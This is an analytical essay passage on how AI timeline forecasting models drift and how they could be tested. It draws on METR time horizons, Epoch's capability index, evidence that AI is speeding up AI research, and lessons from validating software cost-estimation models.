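All three kinds of drift have affected AI timeline models in only a few years. The clearest change in a constant is in the doubling time of METR's time horizons, which was originally about seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, which means that time horizons grow about 10-fold in a year instead of 3.3-fold.

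Forecasters deciding whether to use only the latest models face the same choice as the firm with twenty years of projects. The trend since 2019 includes models that companies built with older methods, while the trend since 2024 rests on fewer models and may partly reflect chance. According to the post, the acceleration could also come from METR's choice of tasks. These are coding tasks, which the companies have concentrated on, so progress elsewhere may be slower.

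Algorithmic progress is harder still to treat as a constant. Researchers measure different rates on different tasks, and most of the gains from 2012 to 2023 depended on the scale of training. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for a small model but cuts it to a tenth for a large one. Someone who tests only small models will measure a twofold gain, while the companies training the largest models get a tenfold gain. A forecaster who applies the measured rate to much larger runs is extrapolating beyond the data.

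The move towards using more compute at inference, when a trained model answers questions or carries out tasks, affects what "compute" means. Chips differ in memory and in how fast they communicate with each other, and both matter a great deal at inference. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that inference can improve much more than raw FLOP per second does.

To capture this, Epoch AI introduced a separate index of inference performance in November 2026. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If both rates lasted for three years, the capacity to run agents would grow about 97-fold and computing capacity only 18-fold, so a model that counts only FLOP would leave out most of the growth in capacity to run agents.

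Inference also makes R harder to define. A system trained with 10^27 FLOP might solve a problem after an hour of thinking, while another trained with 10^28 FLOP solves it in a minute. The training compute needed to solve the problem therefore depends on how long the system thinks. A forecaster who gives a single value for R has to assume how long the system may think and what that will cost.

This is one reason to be wary of effective compute as a single number. In August the AI Futures Project called the idea that one figure for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught". It also pointed out that effective compute itself depends on some measure of capability. To say that new algorithms are three times as efficient, a researcher has to show that they reach equal capability with a third of the compute, and different tests of capability can give different answers. For this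 reason, the group's website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index by default instead of effective compute.

The same update relied less on time horizons and more on coding uplift, which is harder to measure but easier to connect to the Automated Coder. Forecasters also disagreed strongly about whether the time-horizon trend was superexponential.

To build its index, Epoch AI fits a curve for each benchmark that relates a model's general capability to its expected score. The index's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index was new, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks together, so new results can slightly change an old model's score even if nobody has retested that model.

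On 4 November 2026, Epoch changed the method behind the index to a Bayesian one. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the aim was to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allow direct comparisons between models. Epoch was improving its statistics rather than responding to drift, but the change still affects forecasts that use the index. In August, the AI Futures Project took 161 as the current value, with growth of about 15 points a year. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. A rise of 13 points in three months would be more than ten months of progress at the earlier rate, but some of it could come from the new method.

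*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) points out that the new version also depends on how Epoch treats perfect scores. The usual S-shaped curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability, and modelers usually replace it with a slightly lower score. On a standard curve, a score of 99% puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's midpoint, while 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. The choice of replacement matters more as models get more perfect scores, and the best models, which matter most for forecasts, get the most.

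Even an accurate index may not measure what a forecaster cares about. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on its index. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### When AI speeds up its own development

Drift usually comes from outside the model. A new programming language changes the relation between lines of code and effort, but COCOMO's estimates play no part in the language's invention. With AI, the progress that forecasters are trying to predict can itself change the model's inputs. Davidson and the AI Futures Project both include this feedback in their models.

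If effective compute keeps growing 10-fold, or one order of magnitude, a year, closing the earlier gap of six orders of magnitude takes six years. If AI's help gradually raises the rate as the gap closes, to two orders of magnitude a year by the end, it takes 4.2 years. If the rate reaches four orders of magnitude a year, it takes 2.8 years. Data from years when AI did hardly any of the research fit all three cases equally well.

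METR's assessment of Anthropic, which estimated a doubled pace and an 80% share for AI, is the most detailed evidence that this feedback has begun. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment between August and October 2026. The team studied internal results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, though it thought causes other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

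The factor of two compares progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.) Lorica notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may not have accelerated as much.

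Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the release of Claude Mythos, and that its rate did not lastingly change. He thinks the unreleased internal models rule this out. The two readings imply very different dates, because a single jump would bring a milestone forward by a fixed amount, while a faster rate would shorten the entire remaining wait.

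Forecasters had not expected such a large speed-up so soon. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz was less surprised, partly because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5.

Feedback can also cause errors in a model that already includes it. Until August, the AI Futures Model assumed that current progress was about as fast as it would have been with human researchers alone. This assumption was harmless when AI contributed little, but as AI contributes more, it causes the model to count that contribution twice.

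Suppose time horizons double every four months and an Automated Coder needs 12 more doublings. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, each doubling takes 0.39 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and all 12 take 4.7. A modeller who assumes a human-only growth rate of 10-fold a year will calculate 0.33 per doubling and a total of only 4. At the actual rate of 15-fold a year, it takes four years to reach 4.7 orders of magnitude but only 3.4 years to reach 4. The forecast is therefore seven months too early, because the modeller left out AI's help when calculating the requirement but included it when calculating how soon the requirement would be met. The group fixed this in its August update.

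The strength of the feedback will depend on what is causing the current acceleration. Cotra argues that a constant speed-up would not be enough to sustain even today's rate of progress, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

In a second post on the subject, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts numbers on his argument that extra computing power for experiments, as distinct from training, explains much of the acceleration. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

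software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

To double progress through labour alone, AI would have to make researchers 3.5 times as productive. But if research compute rises by the same factor as labour, doubling both is enough, and labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by that share would attribute 44% of the acceleration to AI, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

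AI would still indirectly cause the rest, since its help made the extra computing power worth having. But that part of the feedback is limited, because a company can move chips from other uses to research only until it has none left to move. After that, its research compute can grow no faster than its total supply. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year.

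## What tests should an AI timeline model have to pass?

If AI has begun to speed up its own development, forecasters need to notice quickly when a timeline model stops working. Software researchers have tested cost models for decades, and some of their tests proved as unreliable as the models. Anyone designing tests for timeline models can learn from those mistakes.

### How MMRE rewards low guesses

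The usual measure of accuracy, MMRE, penalizes overestimates much more than underestimates. Shepperd and MacDonell give an example of two projects whose estimates are both wrong by 90 units of effort and by a factor of ten. The first was estimated at 100 units and took 10, an error of 900%. The second was estimated at 10 units and took 100, an error of 90%.

A modeller can therefore improve the MMRE by guessing low. Suppose two projects look identical at the start, but one takes 50 person-months and the other 200:

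| Estimate for each project | Relative errors | MMRE | Average miss in person-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% and 75% | 38% | 75 |
| 100 | 100% and 50% | 75% | 75 |
| 125 | 150% and 38% | 94% | 75 |

An estimate of 125 person-months gives the right total budget but the worst mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE). A firm that chose the model with the best MMRE would budget 100 person-months for 250 person-months of work. Software projects already tend to run over their estimates, so choosing a model by MMRE favours underestimation, which is the mistake firms are most likely to make.

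The same bias would affect growth rates in a timeline model. Assuming 2.5-fold growth when the real figure is 12-fold gives a relative error of 79%, while the reverse mistake gives 380%. Both mistakes make the forecast wait wrong by a factor of 2.7, because the wait depends on the logarithm of growth, so it makes more sense to score growth rates by their logarithms.

### Are the estimates better than guessing?

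Shepperd and MacDonell recommend comparing every model with random guessing. To guess the effort of a project, they pick another project from the same data at random and use its actual effort. They repeat this about a thousand times to find the average miss from guessing, then calculate:

standardised accuracy = 100 × (1 − model's average miss ÷ average miss from guessing)

A perfect model scores 100, and a model no better than guessing scores 0. They used this scale to rescore three published studies that Shepperd had co-written. Most of the methods in those studies were forms of estimation by analogy, which bases an estimate on the most similar past projects.

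| Data | Method | MMRE | Standardised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 telecoms projects | analogy | 99% | −17 |
| | regression to the mean | 84% | −3 |
| 18 projects (Telecom1) | analogy | 39% | 50 |
| | linear regression | 86% | 54 |
| 77 projects (Desharnais) | analogy | 52% | 45 |
| | analogy with selected attributes and projects | 31% | 68 |

The first study compared two methods, and both were worse than guessing. In the second, analogy seemed much better than regression on MMRE, but regression had the smaller average miss, and the difference between them could easily be chance. Analogy had estimated 123 for a project that took 992, but this eightfold underestimate added less than 90% to the sum of relative errors.

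The third study's result held up, but the best method reduced the average error by only about two thirds of a standard deviation compared with guessing, which statisticians usually call a medium effect. Selecting better attributes alone improved on plain analogy by a statistically significant amount, but too little to matter in practice.

Shepperd and MacDonell chose these studies for convenience, so the results don't show how common such problems are. But they say it was "depressingly easy" to find problems with published conclusions.

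### When the contest itself is unreliable

With real data, nobody knows which method should perform best. Myrtveit, Stensrud and Shepperd (2005), in *Reliability and Validity in Comparative Studies of Software Prediction Models*, avoided this problem by simulating the data. They took a formula for effort, added random variation similar to that in a set of Finnish projects, and generated 1,000 samples of 40 projects each. They then compared regression, which used the same form of equation as the true formula, with estimation by analogy. In every sample, they left out one project at a time and predicted it from the rest, as researchers normally do.

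Regression should have beaten analogy, but the winner depended almost entirely on the choice of error measure. Analogy won in 99.4% of the samples under MMRE, which divides each miss by the actual effort, but in only 2.8% when each miss was divided by the estimate instead.

Better measures helped, but analogy still scored better between 8% and 31% of the time on three of them, including the average miss. A researcher normally has only one sample, so even with a sensible measure they can pick the wrong method by chance. Myrtveit and colleagues had given analogy a slight advantage by tuning it separately for each measure, but this can't explain the reversal.

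The second study in the table above, from 1997, became one of the most influential papers in its journal. In *Estimating software project effort using analogies*, Shepperd (2025) reviews what it got right and wrong. He still defends its "no peeking" rule, which excluded information that a manager wouldn't have at the start of a project, such as lines of code. Kemerer's test broke this rule. Shepperd also warns that researchers can peek by accident, for example by using all the data to choose the best attributes before setting some projects aside for testing.

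Shepperd admits that he and his co-author wanted analogy to win and that this may have influenced their choices without their noticing. He now recommends registering the analysis in advance and reporting both the typical accuracy and how much it varies. Nobody can exactly reproduce the 1997 study, because some of the data have disappeared from the web and the software no longer runs.

### What official guides require

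US procurement rules allow companies to base proposals on parametric estimates, according to the *Parametric Estimating Handbook*, a guide for the people who prepare, evaluate and negotiate them. The evaluation can include a technical review and a contract audit, so a company may have to defend its formula to a sceptical customer.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, explains in *Cost Estimating Methods* how to make a cost formula defensible. Estimators should present the formula with its statistics, assumptions and data sources, check with engineers that each input plausibly drives the cost, and review the formula periodically in case the data have become outdated.

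An AI timeline model should also stay close to the range of its data. GAO considers a formula based on programs of 10,000 to 250,000 lines of code inappropriate for a program of a million lines. Another formula, based on sites with 7 to 47 workstations, puts the cost of setting up a site at $82,800 plus $26,500 per workstation. For a site with no workstations, it still gives a cost of $82,800, even though there is no work to do.

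GAO's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* also recommends that estimators document and archive their data, keep past estimates, and remove unusual projects only with good reason. GAO warns that without such records, estimators can't challenge optimistic assumptions.

The guide also gives an example of why outside estimates matter. In 2004 the office running a US military satellite programme estimated its cost at about $6 billion, assuming that the new system would have ten times the capacity of its predecessor at half the cost and weight. A separate Pentagon cost group found that no past satellite programme had both raised capacity and cut weight, and estimated $8.7 billion. Officials used the lower figure, although the satellite's weight had already more than doubled since the programme began.

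No timeline model could meet GAO's rule about range. GAO objects to extrapolating four times beyond the data. METR's tests can reliably measure time horizons of up to about 16 hours, and Lifland's requirement of 125 working years is more than 15,000 times that. Since a timeline model has to extrapolate, it is more useful to ask which parts of it someone can test before the milestone arrives.

### Seven tests for timeline models

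| Test | Closest current example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dated, measurable predictions of intermediate steps | AI Futures Model, which gives probabilities for AI's speed-up of research | an agreed way to measure the speed-up |
| 2. Backtests of components on frozen data | Cotra's growth rates, which others have compared with later data | a backtest published with a current model |
| 3. Comparison with a simple trend and with unaided judgement | AI Futures Model, which has a three-parameter version | scores for both versions on the same predictions |
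| 4. Ranges that contain the outcome as often as they should | none | enough dated ranges to score |
| 5. Different curves as well as different constants | AI Futures Model, which users can run with or without a superexponential trend | weights based on how well each curve predicted new data |
| 6. An archive of every version, with every prediction scored | the published grades for the AI 2027 scenario | scores for the predictions dropped in August |
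| 7. Testing by people who did not build the model | AI 2027 timelines model, whose mistakes outside critics found | regular outside tests of current models |

Parts of this list have support in the literature. Software researchers already use baselines and held-out data, and GAO requires archives. For AI forecasts, Sarma and colleagues recommend observable triggers, published sensitivity analyses, comparison with outcomes and independent validation. The list as a whole is a new proposal, and so are these parts of it: backtesting a timeline model component by component, checking how often outcomes fall within its ranges, and scoring its dropped predictions.

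Other current models do less well. Kwa's model and the 2025 update of Davidson's model give dates by which AI could do a certain share of research, but there is no agreed way to measure that share, so they only partly meet the first test. GATE lets users vary many assumptions, which helps it meet the fifth, but Epoch AI, which developed it, advises against relying on its exact numbers.

### Predictions that events can contradict

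Intermediate predictions can turn out wrong much sooner than a range as wide as Lifland's for the Automated Coder. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise their assumptions about long timelines if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

A prediction also needs a measure that will still work when the predicted date arrives. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 60% chance of a value between about 15 and 40 hours. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Almost all of the forecast range is above that limit. Forecasters should name a second measure in advance, because one chosen afterwards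 could be picked to make the forecast look good.

Forecasts also need explicit conditions. Because the AI Futures Project now assumes the fastest technically feasible development, it could blame a missed forecast on a slowdown with nontechnical causes. It could prevent this by listing beforehand what would count as such a cause, for example a law limiting the size of training runs.

### A backtest from 2020

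A backtest gives a model only the data available at some past date, then compares its forecast with what happened next. Cotra's growth rates are convenient for this because she published them in 2020 and couldn't have used later data.

Her forecasts for spending and compute per dollar multiply to 2.9-fold yearly growth in training compute up to 2025, and her rate for algorithms was about 1.3-fold. As a simple rival, take the same compute forecast but leave the algorithmic trend as Hernandez and Brown measured it, at 1.7-fold. For the outcome, take the later estimates in Astral Codex Ten, which are 3.6-fold for compute and 3-fold for algorithms. Over five years, in orders of magnitude, the growth comes to:

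| Component | Cotra's forecast | Unadjusted trend for algorithms | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Algorithms | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Effective compute | 2.9 | 3.5 | 5.2 |

Both forecasts were much too low, but the simple one was closer. Cotra's adjustment for the difficulty of transformative AI added about 0.6 orders of magnitude to her forecast's error.

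The rest of the error in her forecast of algorithmic progress was harder to avoid, because even the fastest trend in the evidence she considered, 1.9-fold a year, would have given only 1.4 orders of magnitude in five years.

The result for algorithms is less reliable than the one for compute. If the true rate since 2020 was 1.7-fold, which is within the range of published estimates, the simple trend was exactly right and Cotra was only slightly too low. The test also covers only one five-year period. A fuller test would start again from 2016, 2018 and 2022, using only the papers available in each year.

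Backtests can also reveal mistakes in code, such as the faulty formula that titotal found by running the AI 2027 timelines model back to 2022.

### Simple rivals

Random guessing is a sensible baseline for software cost models because a firm can draw its guesses from many finished projects. For a quantity that changes over time, the nearest equivalent is assuming that the current trend continues. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes such a forecast and calls it naive. On its scale, the best models had been improving by 0.55 units a year, and extending that trend to October 2028 adds about 1.8 units, or twice the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5. A complex model that includes AI speeding up AI research should predict the 2028 score better than this trend line. If it doesn't, its extra parts have not yet improved its forecasts.

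Unaided judgement is the other rival, and it has a mixed record. Cotra's judgement made her algorithmic forecast worse, and the superforecasters' judgement about spending was worse still. But in the time-horizon forecast above, the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and the forecaster raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours early in the year, which suggested that both figures were too low and that the adjustment was in the right direction. These few cases can't settle whether judgement helps. To find out, forecasters would have to record the trend, their own guess and the model's output for many quantities, then score all three.

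### Do the ranges contain what happens?

A forecaster who gives 80% ranges should be right about eight times in ten. Suppose someone publishes ten such ranges for unrelated quantities. If the ranges are sound, the chance that exactly k of them contain the outcome is:

C(10, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(10−k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k ranges out of ten. The chance is 2.6% for five hits, 0.6% for four and 0.1% for three or fewer, which makes about 3% in total. Five hits or fewer would therefore be good evidence that the ranges are too narrow. Six would be much weaker evidence, because even sound ranges give six or fewer 12% of the time.

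Ten ranges are also too few to catch most overconfident forecasters. A forecaster whose 80% ranges contain the outcome only 60% of the time still gets six or more hits in 63% of cases. With 20 ranges and a pass mark of 13, a well-calibrated forecaster still fails only 3% of the time, but the overconfident one passes in only 42% of cases.

The calculation assumes that the outcomes are independent, but AI outcomes usually aren't. If AI progress is slower than expected, benchmark scores, revenue and coding uplift may all fall short. In the extreme case, where all ten ranges succeed or fail together, sound ranges produce no hits 20% of the time. Ten forecasts for the same month may therefore provide little more evidence than one. It helps to spread them over several years and include quantities that can move separately, such as chip prices and survey results.

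Very wide ranges would pass this test easily, so if two forecasters' ranges hold up equally well, the forecaster with the narrower ranges is more useful. The AI 2027 scenario can't be tested this way because it gave single numbers. For Kokotajlo's August forecast, which can be tested, the speed-up that his group inferred in November counts as one bad miss.

### Changing the shape of the curve

Most modellers run their models many times with different constants. If every run uses the same kind of curve, the results leave out a larger source of uncertainty, the choice of curve, as titotal's six curves for time horizons showed.

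In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve, and its growth had begun to slow in June 2025. They noted that these errors measure fit to past data and that the two curves had been fitted in different ways. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, rather than make a rigorous forecast of their own.

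A curve of this shape levels off at twice the height it has reached when growth starts to slow. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve can't level off much above five hours. METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, eleven days after the paper's date of 9 February 2026. METR had switched to a larger set of tasks in the meantime, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

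The curve that fit the old data better failed on the next important model. METR had already pointed out that the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling a lot.

This doesn't rule out a later slowdown. Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which progress comes from several technologies, each with its own S-curve. Growth looks exponential while new technologies keep arriving and levels off when they stop. A timeline model could include a curve like this alongside exponential and superexponential ones, and reweight them after each new measurement.

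### Keeping the whole record

When the AI Futures Project graded its scenario in August, it left out some earlier predictions, including a bad miss on a coding benchmark. There may have been good reasons, but leaving predictions out can easily distort a score. Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions, and progress is at 100% of the forecast pace on five and 40% on the other five. The average is 70%. Dropping three of the slow ones raises it to 83%.

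GAO's rule about unusual projects suggests a remedy. Forecasters can stop tracking a measure that has become useless, but they should keep its last score in the total and explain why they stopped. They can also publish a second total without it.

An archive also needs the exact version of the model behind each forecast, since the score for time horizons in AI 2027 depended heavily on whether the group used its faulty graph or a run of the model. METR's page on time horizons is a good example. It dates every addition, keeps the 2025 results alongside the newer ones, links to the data and code, and notes that METR corrected a mistake in March 2026. Modellers should also save a copy of the program that still runs on other people's computers, so that it isn't lost as Shepperd's software was.

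### Letting outsiders test the model

A model's builders can miss mistakes that an outsider finds quickly. Besides the faulty formula, titotal found places where the published description of the AI 2027 timelines model did not match its code. In software cost modeling, a second student's test did not reproduce CHECKPOINT's excellent results.

According to Sarma and colleagues, independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential timeline models or look for errors in their code. titotal's work is an exception, but it was one critic's effort and covered only part of a model that its builders have since replaced. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the companies whose future they predict. This is difficult when those companies hold the best data, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show.

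### Can anyone test a forecast of something new?

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Kwa writes that backtesting his model probably isn't feasible, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

He is right about the model as a whole, but some parts have a longer history. Researchers can backtest growth in compute and algorithms separately, as in the example from 2020. Kwa also suggests getting better data on automation by having older AI models attempt the tasks that people now give to newer ones. Researchers could use the results to reconstruct how the share of work that AI can do has changed.

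Suppose the best models could do 20% of research tasks one year and 40% the next, while effective compute grew 13-fold. In Kwa's equation, the ratio of tasks AI can do to tasks it can't rises by the same factor with every 13-fold increase. That ratio went from 0.25 to 0.67, a factor of 2.7, so another 13-fold increase should bring it to 1.8, or 64% of the tasks. If compute grows 13-fold again in the third year and the measured figure is only 45%, the equation or the measurements are wrong. The test would still reveal little about the last few percent of tasks, which may be the hardest.

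A more basic objection is that transformative AI will arrive only once. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters who do well on short, clear questions may do badly on long, vague ones. Passing these tests therefore can't prove that a model's final date is right. Two models with the same growth rates would do equally well on every test of growth, even if one required 10^30 FLOP and the other 10^35. At 12-fold annual growth, their dates would differ by more than four and a half years. Failing a test is more informative, because it shows that at least one part of the model needs to change.

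Forecasts can also influence events. Sarma and colleagues compare them to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Chip companies adopted that rate as a target. If AI companies invest more because they believe a forecast of rapid growth, the forecast may come true partly because of that investment. This is less of a problem for predictions about what a given amount of compute can achieve, since a company can't choose that the way it can choose how many chips to buy.

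Some people value timeline models even without such tests. When titotal argued that people shouldn't base life decisions on models that have neither a strong conceptual justification nor empirical support, AI Futures Project replied that the alternative is intuition alone, and that combining intuition with a model is better. It compared its scenario to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can help planners prepare even if they can't predict how a war would go.

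A model can help people reason even if its date is wrong. The three-parameter uplift model, for example, shows that the doubling time matters more than today's uplift. The claim that models improve people's forecasts can also be tested. Forecasters could write down a date or a number before seeing the model's output and another afterwards, then later score both. Researchers did much the same with the 14 software project leaders who gave estimates before and after seeing those of two commercial models.
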